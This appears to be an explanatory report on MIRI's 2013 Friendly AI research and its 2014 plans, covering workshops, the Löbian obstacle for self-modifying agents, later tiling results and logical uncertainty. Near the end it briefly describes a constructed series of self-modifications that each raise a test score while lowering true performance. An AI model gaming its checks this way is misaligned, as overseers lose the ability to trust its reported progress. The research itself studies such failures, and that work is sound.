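# MIRI's "2013 in Review: Friendly AI Research" and its priorities for 2014

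## What did MIRI's review of 2013 report, and what did the institute plan for 2014?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI (2024) recounts that the founders wanted to bring such systems about as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to making powerful AI safe. It called this goal Friendly AI, meaning a stably self-improving AI with humane values.

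On 18 February 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, published the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a personal assessment of the institute's year. In 2013 MIRI had focused for the first time on producing technical Friendly AI research for the public, and Muehlhauser wanted to judge whether the change had been worthwhile.

### The move from outreach to mathematics

From about 2006 to 2012, the institute put most of its effort into outreach, including the Singularity Summit conferences and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning and AI. It then gave up most of that work. A new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training in reasoning, Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute took its present name. The institute spent dozens of hours planning between January and March 2013, with advice from more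 than twenty outsiders. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would do less outreach and shift its research toward the mathematics of Friendly AI.

The reasons were largely about comparative advantage. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun similar outreach, with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. Expository writing looked less urgent because Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence was forthcoming. Strategic research (the study of how AI is likely to develop and what people can usefully do about it now) still seemed valuable, but very few people could do it well, and it rested on assumptions that many academics did not share. Mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing those assumptions. For example, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers read and commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

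Muehlhauser gave further reasons in an October 2013 conversation, which MIRI (2014) published as a transcript. He expected certain strategic insights to come only from trying to design the systems. He also thought technical problems would attract stronger thinkers, whom he could then interest in strategy. Yudkowsky argued that MIRI should handle the problem because civilization did not seem to be doing so.

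The institute divided its open problems into philosophy problems and math problems. Philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too confusing to state precisely. Math problems were those someone could already write down, and many of those in the 2013 work came from mathematical logic.

A formal theory consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from n to n + 1, addition, multiplication and induction. Because one can code sentences and proofs as numbers, PA can also express facts about its own proofs. For any sentence φ, the sentence □φ ("box φ") is the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of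 φ. Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, since checking a proof is only a calculation. But PA cannot in general prove that □φ implies φ. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only when it also proves φ.

### The workshops

MIRI relied mainly on research workshops and held five in 2013. At a trial workshop in November 2012, four researchers had spent a week together and produced the core of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", a paper on how a reasoner can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Each workshop cost about $5,000, and MIRI preferred such cheap experiments to early hiring.

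Logical omniscience is the assumption, standard in probability theory, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent which acts on proofs seems able to trust only successors that use a weaker theory than its own. Robust cooperation concerns programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything.

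| 2013 | Length | Participants | Subject | Chief result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 weeks | 12 (5 for the whole time) | As many open problems as possible | Progress on definability of truth, on robust cooperation and on one approach to the Löbian obstacle |
| July | 1 week | 8 | Logical omniscience, Löbian obstacle | One result, which Abram Demski wrote up as a blog post |
| September | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | Extensions of robust cooperation, some progress on formalizing updateless decision theory, new toy problems |
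| November (Oxford) | 1 week | 11 | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents | Theory that fed into the December meeting |
| December | 1 week | 13 | The same as November | Seven technical reports |

The April meeting was partly a test of which problems were tractable and which people could help. Muehlhauser said the July meeting produced less per day than the April one.

In all, 35 researchers took part, and seven more people visited for a first day. Fifteen of the 35 had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics, but only three were faculty at assistant professor level or above. MIRI also received 227 serious applications for future workshops between June and the end of the year. It had judged 60 of the applicants promising and was still processing 47 applications. Of the promising applicants, 23 attended a workshop in 2013, and about half of those had had little or no previous contact with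 MIRI. So the workshops reached beyond the institute's existing circle, though mainly to graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers.

### The open problems

Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials. MIRI also set out to describe its research problems in writing, and Muehlhauser counted four such descriptions in 2013. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents (agents that approve successors of nearly their own design) concerns the Löbian obstacle. The paper on robust cooperation by Patrick LaVictoire and co-authors concerns programs that read each other's code. The other two descriptions were about logical decision theory and naturalized induction.

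In April, Alex Altair, then a MIRI researcher, wrote up logical decision theory in a paper on "Newcomblike" problems. These are modeled on Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. A player who considers only what the choice can cause will take both boxes, since the money is already in place, and will usually leave with $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, the closed box alone pays 1,000,000p dollars on average, and both boxes pay 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. Taking only the closed box therefore pays more on average whenever p is above 0.5005.

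Logical decision theory treats the agent as a deterministic program and assumes that the predictor has in effect worked out what this program does. Under this theory, the agent should choose as if it were setting the program's output everywhere that output matters, including in the prediction. It is hard to say what would follow if the program returned something other than what it does return, because for a deterministic program that supposition is a logical contradiction. Altair did not solve this problem. Muehlhauser valued the paper because it was shorter and more formal than the forum posts and 117-page report that preceded it.

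Naturalized induction starts from a scheme that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A learner receives one bit at a time from an environment and must predict the next. Its hypotheses are the programs that could be generating the bits, and a program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The learner drops the programs the data contradict and predicts with the weighted vote of the rest. This scheme treats the learner as separate from its environment and connected to it by a single channel. But a real AI is a physical part of the world it is learning about, and that world can alter it or switch it off. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked what would replace Solomonoff's answers in that setting: which environments contain a given algorithm, what makes one environment simpler than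 another, and how to score the agent.

MIRI tried a new way of writing up its work on naturalized induction because the tiling agents paper had taken about two months of researcher time. Yudkowsky put rough notes in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger worked with others to turn them into readable posts. The first post appeared in December 2013.

### Muehlhauser's verdict

Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had made about as much public-facing progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all of 2000–2012, and possibly more. The earlier public work was limited to a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers. He called the result "good but not particularly surprising", since the institute had not tried to make public-facing progress before. But he added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in 2000–2012 than MIRI and its workshops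 made in 2013. Most of Yudkowsky's work was unpublished at the time, so outsiders could not check this claim. MIRI later counted ten technical papers and reports for 2013 but described seven of them as uncommonly short, so the total should be discounted somewhat.

The workshops had mixed success in meeting their three aims. They produced results and identified people to hire, and MIRI expected two participants to join in the first half of 2014. They also introduced many researchers to the subject, but this led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped.

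Muehlhauser drew five lessons. One was that MIRI should keep operations work away from researchers, even if the resulting staff ratio looks odd (MIRI ended 2013 with four operations staff and one researcher). Another was that MIRI needed more experienced participants, since nearly all of those it had attracted were under 30 and had published little.

The third and fourth lessons are in tension. Muehlhauser thought a broad community could do much of the research without calling it Friendly AI, and had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers on self-improving programs. Yet people seemed to make more useful progress when they thought of the work as Friendly AI research. Someone who wants only a publishable theorem can spend years on a related question that doesn't serve the original purpose. If both lessons hold, outside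 mathematicians are easy to interest but hard to keep working on the relevant problems, which may explain some of the lack of independent work.

The last lesson was that communication style matters a lot. The top researchers MIRI wanted as collaborators complained most often that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth reading. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Stanford, had made a related point in a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) summarized. He thought cultural distance was perhaps a bigger barrier than the number of unfamiliar steps in the argument, and would have introduced the subject through software errors in the autonomous systems that people increasingly rely on.

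### The priorities for 2014

The review's scattered statements about 2014 mostly concern people and exposition. MIRI aimed to hire the two workshop participants, find expository writers, attract more senior researchers, and finish the posts on naturalized induction. The review has no ranked list of technical problems for 2014, so this report takes the technical priorities from two later documents.

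In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014), Muehlhauser set MIRI three goals for the next six to twelve months: more Friendly AI research, more researchers, and heavy fundraising, with a stretch target of $1.7 million for the year. He had found that newcomers struggled to contribute at workshops, so new research would come from "veterans", individual visitors and staff, while newcomers would get tutorials and an overview of the technical agenda. MIRI was also considering cash prizes, for example for the winning decision algorithm in a tournament of programs that read each other's code, or for a certain kind of solution to the Löbian obstacle. These examples are probably the best clue to which problems MIRI thought were defined well enough for outsiders to work on.

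The overview came out as a technical report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, the two workshop participants MIRI had hired. Soares and Fallenstein divided the task into building agents that reliably pursue their goals, making agents tolerate their designers' mistakes, and specifying good goals. Under reliability they placed four topics, which between them take in most of the 2013 problems:

- realistic world-models, including naturalized induction
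- decision theory
- logical uncertainty, or reasoning about mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out
- Vingean reflection, or reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, which is where the Löbian obstacle belongs

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could work on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with safe AI in particular, and that people could not safely leave to an AI later. They considered program verification important but excluded it because it already had an active research field. Reliability got the most space because it offered the most questions that people could work on immediately. They also called learning what to value "vital", so the order of the agenda does not rank the problems by importance.

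MIRI defended such abstract work by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer could carry out the full search, but programmers could see from the description what their practical shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description of general intelligence. Much of the critics' doubt was about whether general intelligence has such a compact description.

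MIRI's results in 2014 partly matched its plans. Soares and Fallenstein started in April. MIRI counted 14 technical papers and reports for the year, against ten for 2013, although the 14 include the agenda and Bensinger's series of posts. It held only one research workshop, to leave time for recruiting and writing up results. It also started MIRIx, a program of independent study groups, 14 of which were active by the time of the review. Contributions came to $1,237,557, well under the stretch target, after the institute decided to put recruiting ahead of fundraising. Muehlhauser wrote that the research program had grown less than he had aimed for, mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to launch new recruitment efforts. The shortage was of operations staff, which is awkward given the first lesson of 2013. The review of 2014 mentions no research prizes.

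### Doubts from outside

Some informed critics thought the whole direction was wrong. On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky (then co-leader of the charity evaluator GiveWell) and Dario Amodei (then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford). MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements.

Steinhardt argued that logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI, and that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions. Yudkowsky replied that a statistical guarantee covers only the conditions tested. He argued that a thousand successful draws from a stable source can justify trusting the next draw, but ten thousand successes in simulation don't justify the same trust in a single real-world attempt, especially when the system rewrites itself and has since become far more capable.

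Much of the argument was about how late in a system's development developers can add safety. Amodei asked whether a learned vision module would already make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was basically content with such a module, as long as it only supplied information and did not choose how the system modified itself. Steinhardt saw a range of options, from adding safety late, which takes more technical safety work, to building it in from the start, which takes less technical work but much more persuasion of AI developers. Muehlhauser had already granted in the MIRI transcript that the easiest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning". So machine learning's later success does not by itself settle the dispute, but it does make MIRI's position harder to put into practice, because the people building the strongest systems did not start from the kind of architecture Yudkowsky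 thought safety required.

Karnofsky thought that many of the hardest problems would be easier later, with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky answered that there might be no time left by then, and that AI able to help that much might itself be unsafe. Steinhardt and Amodei believed that academics needed only a description in plain English, since they know how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to get a problem 50 to 80 percent solved before handing it to anyone. MIRI struggled to get independent work from its 2013 participants, which fits Yudkowsky's view but fits equally well with the complaint that MIRI explained its problems badly.

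A critic from MIRI's own community raised a different objection on LessWrong, the discussion site that MIRI ran, telling Muehlhauser that the institute was neglecting strategy. The critic thought Friendly AI was even harder than Yudkowsky believed, and worried that workshops would draw talented people into problems closely tied to building general AI, with no way to get them to stop if the work turned out to be harmful. Muehlhauser replied that new strategic insight took a lot of resources to produce, that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy anyway, and that technical work would show how hard and delicate the problem was. When asked what strategic information the workshops had produced, he said there was very little so far. The critic seems to have had the stronger case, at least for 2013, because Muehlhauser also conceded that insiders had not written up years of strategic thinking.

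The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and one program officer spent about 100 hours on the research agenda alone. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research. It likened the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. There was a strong consensus that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario now looks like the relevant one, because in a fall 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until human-level general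 AI.

This assessment is a limited guide to 2013 because the review left out older work, partly to avoid a conflict of interest over Paul Christiano, an adviser who had collaborated with MIRI. It was also not an entirely fresh look, since Steinhardt and Amodei were among the advisers and Karnofsky was one of the decision-makers. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its progress was real, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, citing its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work in describing the problem and the value of having unusual approaches in the field. A year later Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a renewal of $3.75 million over three years.

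### What became of the research at MIRI

MIRI continued its 2013 line of work for about a decade under the name Agent Foundations. From 2017 to 2020, however, it focused mainly on more engineering-heavy research, which Soares said in December 2020 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time and had found governments and the public more receptive than it had thought. The Agent Foundations team left that June to continue independently. MIRI praised the team's work but said Yudkowsky and Soares had grown pessimistic about such research producing significant results soon enough. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time". By December 2025 MIRI was supporting only a small amount of in-house alignment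 research alongside its communications and governance teams (MIRI, 2025). Its updates in autumn 2026 included a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance and a new channel for AI news.

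## How can a self-modifying AI trust a successor that reasons as it does?

An AI that considers rewriting its own program has much the same problem as an AI that considers building another one. It must decide whether a future program will serve its goal, and it usually cannot work out in advance everything that program will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents is about this decision. Such agents are called "tiling" because their design repeats from one generation to the next, as tiles repeat across a floor.

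The agents in the paper act only on proofs. As Fallenstein put the rule in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, an agent that reasons in a formal theory T takes an action only if it has found a proof in T of a → G, where a is the statement that the agent takes that action and G is the statement that its goal is achieved.

In one of the paper's examples, the goal is for two registers to hold numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12. An agent that has found the answer, 2 and 6, can prove that writing these numbers achieves the goal, so it may write them. The agent might instead prefer to build a successor to find the numbers. If the successor follows the same rule, the agent can read its program and prove that it will write a pair only if T proves that writing that pair achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent must also infer "this pair works" from "T proves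 that this pair works".

So the parent needs statements of the form □φ → φ, where □φ now means that φ is provable in the successor's theory. These statements, one for every φ, make up the soundness schema for that theory. The parent could do without this schema by solving the problem itself and checking the successor's answer, which would be easy with numbers this small. But a smarter successor is worth building because it will find actions its parent could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore held that approval must not depend on predicting what the successor will do, and called this the Vingean principle.

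### Löb's theorem and the finite chain

Löb's theorem applies to PA and to any theory T that extends it: T proves □φ → φ, with □ meaning provability in T itself, only if it also proves φ. The proof needs three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, it also proves □φ.
- T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
- T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. Gödel's coding of sentences as numbers makes it possible to write a sentence L for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. Informally, L states "if I am provable, then φ". The argument then runs as follows:

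1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. By the first two facts, T proves that □L implies □(□L → φ), and so that □L and □□L together imply □φ.
3. By the third fact, □L already gives □□L. So T proves □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 3, this gives □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and by the first fact it proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

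In the register example, one instance of the schema is the statement that if T proves that writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal, then it does. This looks harmless to a person who trusts T, but by Löb's theorem T can prove it only if it also proves that 3 and 5 work, even though 3 × 5 is 15. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

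A parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. If the soundness schema for PA is added to PA as new axioms, an agent that reasons in the enlarged theory can approve a successor that reasons in PA. That agent's own parent needs a theory enlarged twice, and so on. An agent that starts a hundred levels up can have a hundred generations of descendants, but the last one reasons in plain PA and cannot approve a successor that does the same. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, is odd because each agent reasons correctly, and nothing about the goal or the environment explains why later agents should reason in weaker theories.

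### What a solution has to do

Four demands on a solution come out of the paper and the discussion around it:

- An agent can approve a successor from a general description of how it decides.
- The chain of successors can go on indefinitely without the agents' theories falling below some initial level of strength.
- A theory that proves "for every n, A(n) is provable" also proves "for every n, A(n)". This is reflective coherence.
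- An agent can rely on theorems from another machine that reasons in exactly the same theory.

The paper's constructions achieve approval from a general description and an indefinite chain. They do not achieve reflective coherence or trust between equals.

Weaver (2013) proved in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that no theory of this kind can be reflectively coherent. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n doesn't code such a proof, a mechanical check shows this, so A(n) is provable. If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). This argument can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves that A(n) is provable for every n. If it were reflectively coherent, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

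### Infinite descent and parametric polymorphism

Since a finite chain of theories runs out, the obvious remedy is an infinite one, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory consists of PA and the soundness schema for the next. Each theory is then defined in terms of the next, without end, so it is not clear that the definition picks out any theories at all. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition like this.

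In this simple form, however, the theories are all inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, and suppose PA proves X. Every Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1. Tₙ also proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. So Tₙ proves 0 = 1. This holds for every n, so X is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

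Marcello Herreshoff's solution was to have Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. A mechanical check can settle this for any particular n, so as long as ZF is consistent, each theory does trust the next. But PA cannot prove that the check will succeed for every n, and this blocks the argument above from reaching 0 = 1. The argument still leads each theory to prove that ZF is inconsistent, and so that the chain of trust stops at some unknown point. An agent using one of these theories can approve its successors indefinitely, but it has a false belief about mathematics.

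Fallenstein's alternative, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to the language, which stands for an unspecified natural number. The new axioms state, in outline, that if κ is above zero and the theory proves some statement about κ, then the same statement holds for κ − 1. An agent acts only if it can prove that its action keeps things safe for the next κ steps. The parent knows that the successor will follow this rule, and infers that the successor's actions will be safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent itself checks the one step before the successor takes over, which gives it the κ steps of safety it needs to prove.

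The drawback is that the theory does not prove that κ is larger than any particular number, so the agent never proves that its line of successors will be safe forever, or even for a hundred steps. Someone reasoning from outside the theory can conclude more, because the axioms are true whichever number κ stands for.

Work on parametric polymorphism continued for longer. Fallenstein and Soares presented it at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence, and a paper that Open Philanthropy later reviewed extended related work to HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs. In December 2014, MIRI released a report by Soares on tiling agents in causal graphs, which builds on the conference paper.

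Weaver called the two constructions "clever" but with "a nonstandard flavor", and thought this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. Weaver's own proposal changes what counts as permission to act. It calls a statement assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, and gives the agent a theory that proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The theory cannot in general infer A from "A is assertible", so Löb's theorem causes no problem. But if A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This lets an agent use the theorems of an assistant that reasons exactly as it does.

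If the successor acts for itself, the parent must vouch for every judgment it might make. Weaver suggested that one could forbid the successor to act and use it only as a theorem prover. For successors that do act, Weaver needed a device much like Fallenstein's, with an unspecified number that drops by one at each generation. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returns to the idea of changing what the agent has to prove. Instead of proving safety directly, the agent shows that proofs of safety will exist in the future. Anyone who already believes the theory is sound can infer safety from provable safety, but the agent still can't.

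### The December 2013 reports

Yudkowsky's report on the procrastination paradox, one of the seven that MIRI released from the December workshop, showed that trusting one's successors can be harmful even when every agent follows a sensible rule. In the paradox, an endless line of agents, one for each moment, share the goal that somebody presses a button at some point. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. An agent can prove that the next one will either press the button or have a proof that someone after it will. If the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. Every other agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

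Herreshoff's theories allow this reasoning, since in each theory whatever the next one proves can be taken as true. The false theorem about ZF therefore matters, because an agent can also prove false statements about what its successors will do.

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a repair worked out with Paul Christiano. The new Tₙ consists of PA and one axiom: if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Each theory now guarantees only the consistency of the next, and everything it proves is true.

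Consistency is a weaker guarantee than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that a mechanically checkable property holds for every number. If the property failed for some number, PA could prove the failure, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. So if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, its theorems of this form are true. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a bounded computation can settle whether the world still exists at any given time. Agents of this kind can pass on such a prohibition indefinitely, but the repair doesn't cover the button-pressers' goal, which requires something to happen at some unspecified time.

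The theories also lose less mathematical strength than one might expect. Tₙ always proves something that Tₙ₊₁ cannot, namely that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, a kind of infinite number, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories must have the same strength by this measure. By contrast, Fallenstein found in another December report that one formalization of parametric polymorphism does lose mathematical strength, so using a single theory throughout did not fully remove the original problem.

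Later work in logic limits how much further the repair can go. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a theorem that no computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. 2-consistency is a stronger guarantee than plain consistency. Every sound theory, meaning one with no false theorems, is 2-consistent, and fully trusting a theory includes trusting its 2-consistency. So the theories in such a sequence can't all be sound while each fully trusts the next, and the choice between Herreshoff's version and Fallenstein's is a real trade-off.

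### Does the obstacle matter for real AI?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a theory in which an agent's trust in its successors makes sense, and the obstacle showed that the simplest theory failed. They did not expect the obstacle to stop anyone from building a self-improving AI.

Hibbard, who was affiliated with MIRI and the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that research on this problem studied the wrong kind of agent. He pointed out that AI had begun to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. He also thought the certainty of proofs was an illusion, because a proof about the physical world depends on assumptions about what the agent will observe and whether its memory is reliable, so its conclusion is no more secure than a statistical estimate. This objection has held up well, since the strongest current systems are trained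 neural networks that do not choose actions by searching for proofs.

Hibbard's other argument is weaker. It relies on the universe having a finite number of possible states, which Hibbard put at no more than 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ over the next trillion years. Gödel's theorems concern infinite domains, and in a finite one a procedure can in principle settle every statement by checking every case. But no agent can check that many cases, and Hibbard accepted that a real agent might have to search for proofs and fail to find some. Such an agent would still want to rely on long calculations without repeating them. Weaver also described this situation, in which a proof may be astronomically long while the proof that it exists is short.

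Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so using probabilities removes the obstacle to trust in its original form. MIRI hoped that a theory of probabilities about one's own beliefs would let an agent trust its successors. But removing the obstacle doesn't establish that an agent will trust them, and Armstrong had no result showing that it would.

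### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) presents such results as mathematical sketches. It replaces proof-based agents with agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which do what they would have committed to before observing anything. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying was worth $45 on average before the flip. Since it already does what it would have committed to, it seems to have no reason to rewrite itself.

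Demski and colleagues describe an agent by its policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. A self-modifying action forces some of the agent's other choices. One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, picks the whole policy at once. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on outward behavior, such as walking west, and not on details such as whether the agent is written in C++. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behavior in which the agent only pretends to modify itself. Under fairness the two have equal value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

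Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because a single calculation fixes every choice and no decision involves trusting a later one. UDT 1.0 is more realistic, since it chooses the response to each observation separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with no memory of what it pressed the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, even though pressing green both times would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

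They therefore avoid these problems in their next theorem by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of the policy's actions must also look at least as good. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's decisions are good.

A further theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure, but allows each self-modification to force only one other choice. The proof compares the value of modifying with the value of leaving the program alone:

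1. By fairness, modifying is worth the same as pretending to modify while the later self happens to take the forced action.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions, one now and one later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that if its later self takes "whichever action belongs to the best pair", even without knowing which action this is.
4. The agent knows its later self will follow the UDT rule, and assumes that the rule picks this same action. So leaving its program alone is at least as good as modifying it.

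This theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle, since the agent does not need to know what its later self will do. But step 3 requires the agent to know how good the later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and called it almost a violation of the principle. The theorems also show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do it.

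A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens step 3. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the alternative by at most ε, because the rest of the proof does not amplify the error. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error shrinks to zero under certain conditions. This is progress because the agent no longer needs logical omniscience.

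But the follow-up still assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. In one of its examples, an action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, while an alternative is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better in either case. Yet if choosing it goes along with the bad case and choosing the alternative goes along with the good one, the agent compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the alternative. Independence is a strong assumption for updateless agents, which people study in large part because choices can carry information about each other.

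The follow-up gives two ways to drop independence. The agent can accept a more limited kind of optimality, under a condition it can check from its own estimates, or it can be required to explore. Exploration is hard to rely on for the most important changes. As Demski and colleagues noted, an agent cannot learn whether a permanent self-modification was good, because it never sees all the consequences in a finite time.

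### A limit on checking improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) addressed a more general question. Many AI systems now propose changes to their own code or instructions, and an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, accepts or rejects each one. Moser and colleagues proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof builds a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Gates that use randomness and have a bounded error rate also fail. Moser and colleagues acknowledged that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can decide about other programs.

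This limit is different from the Löbian obstacle. A gate that only has to avoid bad changes is easy to build, since it can reject everything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents act only on what they can prove, so they are expected to miss some improvements. The Löbian obstacle is that they also fail to approve a successor that reasons just as they do, which is the most ordinary case.

Moser and colleagues recovered a guarantee by testing a limited number of proposals, each for a limited time. If any of those proposals is an improvement as measured by the limited test, a gate can find one. But they also constructed a series of updates in which each one raises the test score and lowers the agent's true performance.

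## How can a reasoner assign probabilities to unproved mathematics and to its own beliefs?

An agent that acts on probabilities instead of proofs avoids the Löbian obstacle in its original form. But it needs probabilities for two kinds of statements that standard probability theory doesn't handle well: mathematical statements it has neither proved nor disproved, such as claims about what a long program will output, and statements about its own probabilities.

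### Logical omniscience

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with probability theory, this person would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. In standard probability theory, a statement is never more probable than what it implies, so the reasoner must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ must get probability 0. The theory therefore rules out 10%, the natural answer for someone who has not done the calculation.

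The usual defense of the theory is that anyone who breaks its laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who assigns φ a probability of 10%. The bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe.

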